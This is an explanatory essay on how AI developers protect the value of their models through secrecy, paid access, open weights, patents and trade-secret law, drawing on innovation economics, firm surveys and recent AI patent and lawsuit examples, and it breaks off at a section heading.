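# Why AI developers choose secrecy, open release or paid access, and what the choice does to safety

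## How innovators profit, and the ways an AI model can be released

A company that has trained an AI model must decide who may use it and on what terms. It can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to a few approved customers, sell access to the public, or post the model's files online for anyone to download. The decision shapes how the company earns back the cost of training. It also largely determines who could misuse the model and who can examine it for faults.

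Economists call the commercial half of this problem appropriability, meaning how well an innovator can keep the profits of an innovation from going to imitators, customers or suppliers. They developed the theory by studying patents, computers and medical scanners, decades before anyone sold access to a language model.

### Why information is hard to sell

The usual starting point is *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962), which treats invention as the production of information. Producing information is risky because nobody can predict from the money spent what the research will find. Copying it is often very cheap, so an inventor who sells a discovery to one buyer may create a competitor who can reproduce the information and undercut the inventor. The inventor could instead use the discovery only in-house, but this brings in little if other firms would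 have made better use of it.

Legal protection helps, but Arrow doubted that any law could protect information completely, because one piece of information is hard to distinguish from similar ones, productive use reveals some of it, and employees take it with them when they change firms.

Buyers also have trouble valuing information before they have it. Suppose a chemist offers to sell a factory a cheaper way to make a dye. The manager cannot tell what the method is worth without hearing it, but after hearing it no longer needs to pay. Enforceable rights over the use of the method would solve this. Where such rights do not exist, Arrow expected buyers to rely on rough guides, such as the average past value of similar information.

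If copying costs nothing, the efficient price of existing information is zero, and at that price nobody earns anything by doing research. Anything an inventor does to earn a return keeps the information from some people who could have used it.

Firms still invent, partly because imitation takes time. *The Logic of Appropriability* (Winter, 2006) shows this with simple algebra. If an innovator can charge a price P for something that costs c to produce, and rivals need a period Δt to catch up, each unit of output per period earns (P − c)Δt during that lead time. With enough sales, this profit may cover the cost of the innovation even without a patent.

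Winter also gives a general test. An invention with cost C goes ahead if the inventor can find at least one strategy for which

S × V > C,

where V is the total benefit the invention yields under that strategy and S is the share the inventor keeps. The two can pull against each other. Take an invention that costs 10, with made-up numbers for the rest. Secrecy yields a total benefit of 30, of which the inventor keeps half, so 15. Wide release yields 400, of which the inventor keeps 5%, so 20. Wide release pays better here, even though the inventor's share is tiny. Cut that share to 2% and the inventor gets only 8, so secrecy is the only strategy that covers the cost, and everyone else loses most of the 400.

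### Who gets the profit

Arrow asked whether society would get enough invention. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 article, Teece asked the narrower question of who makes money from an innovation once it works and people want it. Often it is somebody other than the innovator. Royal Crown sold the first diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi took the market. IBM's 1981 personal computer contained little advanced technology but was an enormous success. Teece explains such outcomes with three concepts.

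The first factor is the appropriability regime, the features of a technology and of the law that make imitation hard (a tight regime) or easy (a weak one). Teece's example of a tight regime is the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. His example of a weak one is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, which anyone can apply after reading a description of it. Patents rarely make a regime tight by themselves, because rivals can often invent around them at modest cost; surveys of firms, discussed in the next section, support this. Trade secrets, meaning valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, work only if the firm can release its product to the public and still keep the underlying technology hidden. Imitation is also harder when knowledge is tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down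 and so passes mainly through people working together.

The second concept is the dominant design. In a young industry, firms compete with very different products, and nobody knows which design will win. Eventually customers settle on one, as they did with the Model T Ford and the Douglas DC-3 airliner, and competition shifts to price and scale. Before then, an innovator in a weak regime is in danger because rivals can modify its basic idea, and one of their versions may become the standard. Teece advises innovators to stay close to users and avoid committing to a design too early, which is difficult when each prototype is expensive. He adds that the pattern fits mass markets better than niches, where several designs can coexist.

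The third is complementary assets, which are whatever an innovator needs besides the invention to earn money from it, such as factories, distribution or after-sales service. Some are generic. A running-shoe factory can make most new designs with the same equipment, and an innovator can hire one on ordinary terms. Others are specialised, meaning that the asset depends on the innovation, the innovation depends on the asset, or both. Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair shops, and those shops were of little use without the engine. Specialised assets take time to build, and their owners know what they are worth.

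Once a design has settled, Teece's predictions about who profits depend mostly on the other two concepts. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel (2008), in *Appropriating the Returns from Innovation*, arrange these predictions in a grid.

| | Generic complementary assets | Specialised complementary assets |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak regime** | Customers get most of the value, because rivals copy the product and push down its price (simple toys) | Owners of the specialised assets get the largest share and the innovator a minority (EMI's CT scanner) |
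| **Tight regime** | The innovator gets most of the value (chip designers that outsource manufacturing) | The innovator and the asset owners share the value according to their bargaining power (biotechnology firms and large drug companies) |

An innovator in a tight regime can license the technology or hire partners, because they cannot easily take it for themselves. In a weak regime with specialised assets, Teece recommends owning the assets that matter most, or at least a minority stake in them if cash is short. He sees no point in building an asset that a rival can build faster and cheaper. He concedes that an innovator in this position will often lose even with the right strategy.

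### EMI and the CT scanner

EMI was a British company known mainly for its records, but it also had an electronics business. In 1967 one of its engineers, Godfrey Hounsfield, began work on a machine that would take X-ray readings through a body from many angles and use a computer to reconstruct a cross-section. Money was tight throughout, and *How CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021) puts the total funding up to the first scan of a live patient, in October 1971, at £69,000. Radiologists whom Hounsfield visited in 1970 thought the machine was an expensive way to get worse pictures, and an early estimate put the world market at 12 machines. But after American specialists saw the results, EMI took several orders at a Chicago trade show in December 1972, each with a non-refundable deposit of $100,000.

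The regime was weak because the scanner combined familiar X-ray and computing technology in a new way, so a capable rival that saw one could work out how to build another. EMI held patents, but Mitchell (1991), in *Playing leap-frog with Elephants*, a teaching case based partly on interviews with employees of EMI and its competitors, reports that most rivals ignored them, expecting that courts would rule them invalid or that they could settle out of court. Courts later upheld some of EMI's claims, and EMI continued to receive royalties, but by then the market had changed.

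The scanner's design had not settled either. Mitchell counts four generations between 1972 and 1976. EMI's first commercial machine took about five minutes per scan, while third-generation machines, which swept a wide fan of rays around the patient, took about five seconds. EMI's engineers in Britain wanted to refine the cheaper second generation, its American staff wanted the third, and in 1978 the company was pursuing both.

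The complementary assets were specialised, and EMI had few of them. Hospitals needed training and fast repairs, and radiologists had long relationships with the big X-ray companies. At the end of 1974 EMI had only five people in sales and service in the United States, and its order backlog soon exceeded a year. General Electric had the country's largest direct sales network for radiology equipment. EMI lost the American lead in 1976 to Technicare, a maker of nuclear imaging equipment, won it back in 1977 and lost it again in 1978. General Electric then overtook Technicare. In October 1979 Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize. The collapse of the scanner business brought EMI down, and it accepted a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries the same year. General Electric later bought what was left of the scanner business.

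This is the standard illustration of Teece's theory, and it fits well, though the textbook version leaves some things out. Sales, service and manufacturing explain why General Electric could arrive late and still have customers waiting, but it also had to build a good scanner. Early third-generation scanners produced images with false rings, and many in the field thought nobody would ever fix the fault. According to Schulz and colleagues, Walter Robb, the head of GE's medical business, bet on the design anyway, probably at the risk of his career, and his engineers solved the problem. New American rules on hospital spending also shrank the market at a bad moment for EMI. Even so, EMI delivered about 1,000 scanners in all, a respectable business by most standards.

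Teece thinks EMI should have found a partner such as Siemens, while Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel think it should have licensed the scanner to General Electric. Either might have worked. But EMI did license one partner, Toshiba, to make and sell its scanners in Japan, and by early 1978, according to Mitchell, Toshiba was using the licensed design to develop its own scanner.

### How later work changed the theory

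In the original framework, the innovator mostly takes the regime as given and plans around it. Gary Pisano and Teece argued in *How to Capture Value from Innovation* (2007) that managers can shape both the regime and the structure of their industry.

A firm can tighten its regime by suing imitators, as Intel reportedly did, but it may also want to loosen it. In 2014, Tesla announced that other companies could use its electric-car patents in good faith without fear of a lawsuit. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel (2016), in *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*, suggest that Tesla wanted its technology to become a standard and hoped to profit from its brand, batteries and factories. A company that owns such specialised assets can gain when the technology around them spreads. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel wrote that it remained to be seen whether Tesla would profit. They also mention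 that some scholars think Apple guarded its personal-computer technology too closely in the late 1980s and so helped IBM-compatible machines to spread.

The 1986 article dealt with a single product. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, turns to "enabling technologies" such as AI, which have many uses, keep improving and make new inventions possible in the fields that adopt them. He expects their pioneers to keep only a small fraction of the value they create, because much of the benefit goes to users in other industries. He also notes that much deep-learning software was already free to download, so a firm using it needed something else to make money from, such as good training data and a distinctive product.

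Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues (2021), in *Profiting from enabling technologies?*, explain why it is harder to hold on to the profits from a technology with many uses. An inventor cannot foresee every use, so patents will miss some. Watching for infringers in ten industries is harder than in one, and each industry requires its own complementary assets. Their example is Echelon, a Californian company that was bought for $45 million in 2018, even though its networking technology had ended up in tens of millions of devices in many industries. The study's statistical evidence comes from European patents with priority dates between 2003 and 2005, so applying it to today's AI companies is a plausible extrapolation.

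### What an AI developer owns

An AI developer has several things that a rival might want. It has ideas, such as a new way to arrange the parts of a neural network, and training methods, which consist of code, settings and a lot of tacit knowledge about what goes wrong in large training runs. It also has the training data and the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. The developer also has a running service and customers, which are complementary assets. The section on selling access covers other complementary assets, especially computing power.

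A model's weights are the product of all the spending on research, data and computing, but they are also a file, and a stolen or downloaded copy works exactly as well as the original. They are an unusually clear example of Arrow's problem because they are expensive to produce and nearly free to copy.

The developer's options run roughly from closed to open:

1. Internal use only. The developer's own staff use the model, perhaps to write software or to help build the next one.
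2. Restricted access. Only approved users get the model, usually on the developer's computers.
3. Paid access. Anyone who accepts the terms can use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which a customer's software sends requests to the model and receives its answers. The weights stay on computers that the developer or a partner controls.
4. Open weights. Anyone can download the weights. The result is an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also discloses its data and training methods.
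5. Full disclosure. The developer publishes the weights together with the training data, the code and an account of the methods.

The boundaries between levels of release are not perfectly sharp. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA language model under restricted access, to approved researchers only, but about a week later someone posted them publicly. Each level also exposes different assets.

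| Option | Ideas and methods | Data | Weights | Service and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Exposed to theft and to departing staff | Exposed to theft | Exposed to theft | No outside customers to lose |
| Restricted access | As above, plus hints in the model's answers | Mostly hidden | Hidden if the developer runs the model; approved users see its answers | A few customers, whom the developer selects |
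| Paid access | As above, with many more people studying the answers | Mostly hidden | Hidden, but rivals can train their own models on the answers | Rivals compete with other models, not with this one |
| Open weights | Model structure visible; training methods hidden unless published | Hidden unless published | Fully exposed | Any firm with suitable computers can sell the same model |
| Full disclosure | Exposed, apart from tacit knowledge | Exposed | Fully exposed | As above, and rivals can also repeat the training |

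Paid access largely solves Arrow's problem, because a customer can try the model and judge its value without receiving the weights. It also meets Teece's condition for a trade secret, which is that the product can be in public use while its technology stays hidden. EMI could not hide its technology this way, because its scanners stood in hospitals where anyone with access could study them. The protection is incomplete, since each answer reveals a little of what the model can do and a rival can collect millions of answers. Training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation.

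A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this protection for that model. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses and sue over violations, but it cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded. In the terms of the later theory, the choice between paid access and open weights is largely a choice of appropriability regime.

### Weights and methods are separate choices

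A developer decides separately whether to publish an AI model's weights and whether to disclose the methods used to build it. People often combine these two decisions by calling models simply "open" or "closed".

Someone who has a model's weights can learn very little from them about how to produce them or how to train a better model. Teece describes something similar in the petrochemical industry. A company that licenses a chemical process also receives the catalyst, but it can't work out how to make more by analysing it, so it has to keep buying from the innovator. Unlike that company, the owner of a downloaded model can copy it forever, so the original developer has no hold over existing users except the prospect of a better model later.

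AI developers release different combinations of a model's weights, data, code and technical details. In 2020 OpenAI published a long paper on its language model GPT-3, with the model's size, structure and main sources of data, and sold access through an API without releasing the weights. In 2023 Meta let anyone who accepted its licence download the weights of Llama 2, but did not name the datasets used to train it. Economists call this selective revealing, or deliberately publishing some parts of a technology while keeping back the parts that earn the profit. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle with no model business to protect, went further in 2024 and released its OLMo model with weights, training data and code.

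## What surveys of firms found about patents, secrecy and lead time

EMI's history shows how one innovator lost its market, but a single case cannot show how often patents fail or what usually works instead. Economists have surveyed corporate research managers to find out. The two best-known surveys are more than thirty years old and cover only American manufacturers. More recent surveys include software companies but omit some of the most useful questions.

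The results depend heavily on whether an innovation is a product or a process. A product innovation is something new that a firm sells, such as a drug. A process innovation is a new way of making something, such as a cheaper way to synthesise that drug.

### The Yale survey

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports the results of the Yale survey of 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. The managers rated each way of protecting an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). They described what was typical in their industry rather than at their own firm, so that nobody had to reveal company policy.

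| Means of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or service efforts | 5.59 | 4.55 |
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.09 | 5.02 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.75 | 3.31 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 |

Lead time and the learning curve (improvement that comes with experience of making something) each scored above 5 for both product and process innovations. Patents scored lower than either. Secrecy scored lowest for products, but higher than patents for processes.

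Managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues said the value of patents was limited mainly by competitors who legally "invent around" them. But in most industries, the typical manager thought a rival would need one to three years to duplicate a major unpatented product, and the most common estimate of the cost was 51–75% of what the innovator had spent on research and development (R&D). The typical manager also thought only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation.

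Levin and colleagues found almost no relationship between an industry's score for lead time and its managers' estimates of how long duplication would take or how much it would cost. They suggest that a head start can be profitable even when rivals copy fairly quickly and cheaply. This fits Winter's algebra, in which a short lead can still bring a large profit if the innovator sells enough during it.

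These ratings are opinions on a scale with no fixed anchor, so one manager's 5 may be another's 4. About 42% of the managers in the final sample replied. Levin and colleagues drew the sample from companies with publicly traded securities, so it largely missed startups. They thought startups might depend more on patents because startups lack sales forces and service networks.

The economist Zvi Griliches raised a more specific problem in comments printed with the study. He reanalysed the answers with a statistic that compares the differences between industries with the differences among managers in the same industry. The result for product patents was 5.5, well above the roughly 1.6 needed for statistical significance, but the result for secrecy was only 1.3. The survey is therefore decent evidence that patents matter more in some industries than in others, but poor evidence about where secrecy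 works best. Griliches also thought that a high score for lead time mostly means that it is good to be ahead, which doesn't explain how a firm gets ahead.

### Why processes are easier to hide, and why drugs are different

A firm wants customers to know what is good about a new product, and a rival can buy the product and take it apart, but a new process can stay inside the factory. Managers in the Yale survey accordingly rated reverse engineering (working out how something was made by studying it) higher as a way to learn about rivals' products (4.83) than about their processes (4.07).

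To patent an invention, a firm must publish a description of it. A rival that reads about a patented process can then use it in secret, and the owner may never find out. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000), a researcher at a chemical company said that if a process was hard to police, the company would "take a second look before patenting."

Drugs are the main exception to the weakness of patents. Drug makers in the Yale survey rated product patents 6.5 out of 7, while computer makers rated them 3.4. Drugs were the only one of the 18 most heavily sampled industries in which most managers rated product patents above every other means of protection. Levin and colleagues attribute this to how easily a molecule can be identified. A court can establish whether a rival's pill contains the patented compound, but it is much harder to decide whether parts of two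 complicated machines do the same job in substantially the same way. Managers estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitating a major new drug by 40 percentage points of the innovator's R&D cost, compared with 7 to 15 points in electronics.

The exception applies more to the drug itself than to how it is made. In Cohen and colleagues' later survey, drug companies reported that secrecy protected 68% of their process innovations and patents 36%. A company can patent a molecule and keep its manufacturing process secret.

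### The Carnegie Mellon survey

Cohen and colleagues wanted a better scale and a wider range of firms. In 1994 they sent questionnaires to 3,240 industrial laboratories in the United States and received 1,478 replies, of which they analysed 1,165 after dropping very small firms. They asked each manager to estimate the share of the firm's recent innovations for which each means of protection had been effective, rather than to rate its effectiveness. Managers chose from five bands, and the averages below use the midpoints of those bands.

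| Means of protection | Product innovations | Process innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Secrecy | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Complementary manufacturing | 45.6% | 43.0% |
| Complementary sales and service | 42.7% | 30.7% |
| Patents | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| Other legal means | 20.7% | 15.4% |

The columns add up to far more than 100% because firms combine several kinds of protection. A company may keep a product secret during development and then rely on a head start once it is on sale. Complementary manufacturing and sales, which are among Teece's complementary assets, tended to go with lead time, while patents and secrecy mostly formed separate groups.

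Patents ranked last among the major means of protecting both products and processes. Secrecy protected almost exactly the same share of products as of processes. Secrecy ranked first for processes because most other means worked less well there, which complicates the rule that firms hide processes and show products.

Secrecy also ranked much higher than it had in the Yale survey. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries that appeared in both surveys, using only firms with sales of at least half a billion dollars to match the larger firms in the Yale sample. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in 24 of the 33 industries, up from none in the Yale survey. For protecting processes, the count rose from 12 to 31.

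The change in questions could explain some of secrecy's rise, but probably not all of it. In a 1995 pilot survey of 236 firms by the US National Science Foundation, which used a rating scale much like Yale's, secrecy also came just behind lead time and well ahead of patents. In Japan, managers who answered the same questions as the Carnegie Mellon sample ranked secrecy lowest among the major means, so the wording does not seem to raise its ranking. Cohen and colleagues did not know the cause, but they suggest that tougher competition made firms value protection more, and secrecy is cheaper and quicker to increase than a head start or a sales network.

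Managers also explained why they had not patented their most recent unpatented invention. The main reason for 24% of them was that the application would disclose too much. About as many said that others could easily invent around a patent, and a larger group said that they could not easily show the invention was new.

Firms still applied for patents on about half of their product innovations. Nearly all wanted to prevent copying, but 82% also wanted to stop rivals from patenting something related, and 59% wanted to avoid lawsuits. In electronics, where one product may contain hundreds of patentable parts, companies often use patents to negotiate access to each other's technology. A large stock of patents is therefore weak evidence that a company depends on them to keep imitators out.

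The new scale has its own drawback because it counts all innovations equally, whatever their value. If patents protect one innovation in ten and that one brings in most of a firm's profit, the survey makes patents look unimportant. This matters most for drug companies, which can earn much of their money from a few products.

### Evidence from software and other industries

Neither survey covers companies that only write software. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, partly fill this gap with US Census data from 2008 to 2015. The Census Bureau sampled more than 40,000 businesses a year, from every industry except farming, and asked how important various legal protections were to them.

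Only 5% of American firms called utility patents, the ordinary kind that cover how an invention works, somewhat or very important, while 14% said the same of trade secrets. These figures are easy to misread because only about 6% of the firms do any R&D, and a firm with no inventions, such as a restaurant, has no use for a patent. The raw sample is more informative because the Census Bureau deliberately included many research firms, so 53% of the companies in it do R&D. In that sample, 35% considered patents important and 52% considered trade secrets important.

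*Innovation and Appropriability* (2023), an earlier and longer version of the study, gives figures of 44% for patents and 67% for trade secrets among information technology companies in the raw sample. The figures for life science companies were closer, at 70% and 76%. Companies that valued one kind of protection tended to value the others too, so secrecy does not simply replace patents.

The Census data are also relevant to the Yale team's suspicion about startups. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found no consistent relationship between a firm's age and the importance it gave to patents or trade secrets. Size mattered much more. Large firms valued every kind of legal protection more highly than small firms did.

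*Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), gives newer figures that leave out firms with no research. It covers businesses that performed or funded at least $50,000 of R&D in 2022. Among software publishers, 52% called trademarks very important, 45% said the same of trade secrets and 16% of utility patents. Among drug makers, 65% called trade secrets very important and 59% said the same of patents. The patent figure for drug makers is uncertain, because NCSES's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* puts it at only 34%.

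These government surveys show that research-minded software firms value trade secrets more than patents. They did not cover lead time, sales networks or manufacturing skill, so they cannot show whether trade secrets or patents matter as much as being first.

### What the surveys predict for AI

Training a model is a process that happens on computers the developer owns or rents, and customers see only the result. If AI developers behave like the surveyed firms, they will keep their training methods secret and seldom rely on patents to protect them. This is the most secure of the predictions drawn from the surveys, because firms in both manufacturing surveys rated process patents poorly, and the reason also applies to AI. A developer that patented a way of preparing training data would have to describe it publicly, and would then struggle to find out whether a rival was using it.

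The model that customers use is a product, so lead time and complementary assets should matter most. Customers need to know what the model can do, so rivals find out too. A developer can profit from being ahead for a while and from having a reliable service that customers already use. The surveys do not show how long an AI developer's lead lasts, and the one to three years typical of manufacturing in the 1980s is no guide to it.

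Paid access blurs the line between product and process, because customers use the model without receiving its weights. A model sold this way should be easier to keep secret than most products managers had in mind when they rated secrecy 3.57 out of 7. Publishing the weights makes the model more like an ordinary product that a rival can buy and take apart.

Anyone can copy published model weights for almost nothing. In the Yale survey, by contrast, managers in only 5 of 127 industries typically thought that a rival could duplicate a major unpatented product for less than a quarter of the original R&D cost. The manufacturing evidence therefore understates how easily rivals can copy a model whose weights are published. It is a better guide to a rival that has no access to the weights and must train a comparable model itself, which is expensive and which few firms can do.

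The reasons behind the scores apply to AI better than the scores do. It would be a mistake to apply the semiconductor industry's secrecy score to AI developers, for example, especially since Griliches found that the Yale survey's answers on secrecy hardly distinguish one industry from another. The reasoning from visibility requires only that outsiders cannot watch a training run but can use the finished model.

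The surveys all asked how firms protect an advantage, and none asked when a firm might gain by giving a technology away. They can help explain why Meta did not name the datasets used to train Llama 2, but not why it let people download the weights.

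## Keeping training methods and weights secret

The surveys suggest that AI developers will keep their training methods secret and seldom rely on patents. Patent filings and recent lawsuits largely fit that prediction, but developers can hide some of their assets much more easily than others.

### What a developer has to hide

A model's architecture, the way the parts of its neural network fit together, is the hardest thing to keep secret. A good idea about architecture may fit on a page, so a rival that hears of it can use it almost at once, as with the simplex algorithm in Teece's example. Nearly all leading language models descend from the transformer, which Google researchers described in a public paper in 2017. A developer can still withhold its own refinements. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, unlike its earlier paper on GPT-3, did not give the model's size or structure. Such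 details get out when engineers change jobs. A developer that publishes its weights also has to reveal the structure, because nobody could run the model without it.

The training recipe is harder to pass on. A lab can restrict access to its code and settings, but the tacit knowledge is in its employees' heads. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj compare part of the training work to a craft. Experienced staff develop a feel for which settings will work, and they solve problems that textbooks don't cover, mostly by trial and error. Similarly, in the early years of genetic engineering, the science was public but the techniques spread slowly, because newcomers had to work alongside the pioneers to learn them. A rival could gain much of a lab's training skill by hiring a few of the right people, but not by stealing its files.

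Much training data comes from public web pages, which any rival can collect. The secrets worth keeping are how the developer chose and cleaned the data and what it added from private sources. Confidentiality agreements with staff and suppliers protect these secrets. The information can still leak through the outside firms that write and label examples, and models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word.

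Weights are an obvious target for thieves because using them takes far less skill than training a model. Developers protect them mainly through computer security, by storing the file on few machines and limiting who can copy it. Sharing weights with even a few outsiders is risky. In January 2024 a version of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Rivals can also use distillation, covered below, to reproduce some of a model's abilities without its weights.

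### Why patents do little for a model

A patent offers protection, usually for 20 years, in return for disclosure. This bargain suits AI models badly.

Only a new invention can be patented, so once AI researchers post a method online, as they often do as soon as they have results, nobody else can patent it. The inventors themselves have a year after publication to apply in the United States, but in Europe they generally must apply before publishing. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), an analysis by a patent consultancy, points out that OpenAI gave away two of its most influential ideas this way, training a model on people's ratings of its answers and the finding that models improve predictably as they grow. Publication does not rule out every patent. Google obtained an American patent on the transformer in 2019, but its rivals kept building their models on the design.

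It is also uncertain which AI patents a court would uphold. Patent law excludes abstract ideas, and Azoulay and colleagues think much machine-learning research may fall into that category. Even so, *Inventing AI* (2026), a report from the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS, counts 209,518 AI patent applications worldwide in 2025. Azoulay and colleagues compare such patents to lottery tickets, which may be worth buying even when their expected value is very low.

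Slow examination is a weaker objection to patenting. A model may be obsolete by the time a patent office decides, but applicants can ask for a faster decision, and IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) reported that OpenAI was doing so.

The difficulty of detecting infringement, described in the previous section, has no such remedy. *The economic and innovation impacts of trade secrets* (Searle, 2021), a review for the UK Intellectual Property Office, confirms that firms struggle to monitor process patents for infringement. A finished AI model rarely shows which methods produced it.

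Png (2017), in *Secrecy and Patents*, turns the choice into a simple model. A product contains several technologies. If the firm patents one of them, a competitor will find a way around the patent with probability α. If the firm keeps it secret, the competitor will work it out with probability ρλ, where ρ depends on the technology and λ is smaller when trade-secret law is stronger. Patents cost more than secrecy, so a patent is worth having only if

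ρλ > α

by a wide enough margin to cover the extra cost. Take some made-up numbers. Everyone can see a new feature in a chat app, so ρλ might be 0.9, while α is 0.6. A patent helps here. For a trick used only in training, ρλ might be 0.2, and with the same α a patent would make imitation more likely even if it were free.

### What the labs patent

The leading labs' filings roughly follow this pattern. According to IFI CLAIMS, OpenAI filed 27 American patent applications in 2025 and Anthropic filed seven, while Google filed 671 AI applications. IFI CLAIMS found no patents from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Google uses AI in a much wider range of products than the younger labs, so the gap does not show that Google protects its language models differently.

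PatentVest found that by July 2026 OpenAI owned 69 patent families, each a group of filings on the same invention. OpenAI had filed 49 of them itself, none before mid-2022, and had acquired the other 20 by buying a chip startup and a database startup. Most of its own filings cover features customers can see, such as how ChatGPT edits a document or how an AI agent clicks on a screen. OpenAI filed the patent for its Canvas writing tool three days before Canvas appeared.

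PatentVest slightly overstates the case when it concludes that OpenAI does not patent the science behind its models. Its own table lists six filings under training, scaling and safety. Another patent describes a method for training a model to operate a computer. A small model learns from hand-labelled video which clicks and keystrokes cause which changes on a screen. It then labels a large amount of internet video, and a second model learns from the labelled video.

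PatentVest says Anthropic developed only about one of its patent families itself and bought nearly all of the other 16 or so, the oldest of which came from IBM. This is hard to reconcile with IFI CLAIMS's count of eight Anthropic filings worldwide in 2025, though both numbers are tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. All such counts also lag behind actual filings, because patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after they are filed.

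OpenAI announced a pledge in October 2024 to limit how it uses its patents, and its *Our approach to patents* (2025) gives the terms. The company will "only use our patents defensively", unless another party makes or supports a legal claim against it or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". A lawyer might argue that the last exception covers an ordinary competitor. Crouch (2024), in *The Substance of OpenAI’s Patent Pledge?*, compares the pledge to Tesla's and suspects that it may be mainly public relations.

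It is also unclear whether the pledge binds OpenAI. Law professor Shubha Ghosh raised this doubt in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge* and added that OpenAI could still sue under copyright, contract or trade-secret law. Courts have given little guidance. *OpenAI's patent pledge*, an academic article, identifies a British case between the vaccine makers Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech as the first in which a judge analysed whether such a pledge is enforceable. In practice OpenAI has given up little, because it relies mostly on protections other than patents.

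### What trade-secret law requires

The owner of a trade secret does not have to register it, and the protection does not expire as long as the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. But the law does not stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently or working it out from the product.

How much protection is reasonable depends on the circumstances. *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) mentions a 1970 case about aerial photographs of a chemical plant that DuPont was building. DuPont had fenced off the site on the ground, and taking pictures from the air was legal, but the court held that the photographs amounted to wrongful industrial espionage. An owner therefore does not need perfect security, though one that leaves its secrets unprotected may lose its claim to them.

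An AI lab that wants to be able to sue over stolen trade secrets must restrict access to its code and weights and have its staff sign confidentiality agreements. It also has a strong reason to review research papers before publication, because publishing a method permanently ends its secrecy. The lab can still publish one technique and keep the others secret.

Firms seem to treat secrecy as a substitute for patents and to use it more when courts will protect it. American states adopted a stronger trade-secret statute at different times from 1981 onwards, and Png compared manufacturers by where they did their research. The statute was associated with 38.6% fewer patents after one year and smaller reductions later. The study does not cover companies that only write software.

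### Staff who change jobs

Trade-secret law works best against someone who takes files. It is much less useful against someone who remembers how things were done.

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left to join OpenAI. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged any misconduct by OpenAI itself, as Reuters' *Federal judge dismisses xAI trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (2026) reported. In June she dismissed xAI's revised complaint without permission to amend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

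In comments on the February ruling, quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, the litigator Sarah Tishler explained that federal law required xAI to show that OpenAI received the secrets and used them. Suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files are not enough on their own. Use is hard to prove when the evidence is in the rival's training code. xAI also brought a separate case against one of its former engineers. A claim against the person who allegedly took the files avoids having to prove what the new employer did.

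Some American states go further and let a court stop someone from taking a job with a competitor. Under the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", an employer can argue that a former employee could not do the new job without using the old employer's secrets. The leading case involved William Redmond, who managed sports drinks at PepsiCo and accepted a job at Quaker, which made Gatorade. Redmond had no non-compete clause and had promised Quaker not to disclose anyone else's secrets, but in December 1994 the court barred him from starting until May 1995.

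Contigiani and colleagues used the spread of this doctrine to test whether stronger secrecy helps innovation. They followed 353,889 inventors between 1976 and 2003 and compared those in states that adopted the doctrine with the rest. They measured innovation by counting each inventor's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. This measure fell by 4–6% after a state adopted the doctrine, although the effect was no longer statistically significant after five years.

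Part of the fall may not reflect a drop in invention, because firms that rely more on secrecy will patent less even if they invent just as much. Contigiani and colleagues therefore looked separately at simpler products, such as chemicals, whose makers have less reason to switch from patents to secrecy, and found that patent quality fell there too. They think the most likely explanation is that inventors put in less effort when they cannot use a good record to get a job with a competitor. They found no such fall for complex products such as computers and electronics, which are closer to AI, so the study is weak evidence about how the doctrine would affect an AI lab.

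The doctrine hardly applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, because both are based in San Francisco, and Contigiani and colleagues list California among the states whose courts have rejected it. California also refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses. Employers elsewhere have more control. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, held some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year.

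Staff movement also reduces the protection a lab gets from holding several secrets. In Png's model, a competitor must get past every patent and every secret before it can compete. If a lab has five secrets and each has an independent 50% chance of leaking, the chance of losing all five is about 3%. The chance is higher if one senior engineer knows all five, because a single resignation could then expose them all.

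### Publishing less

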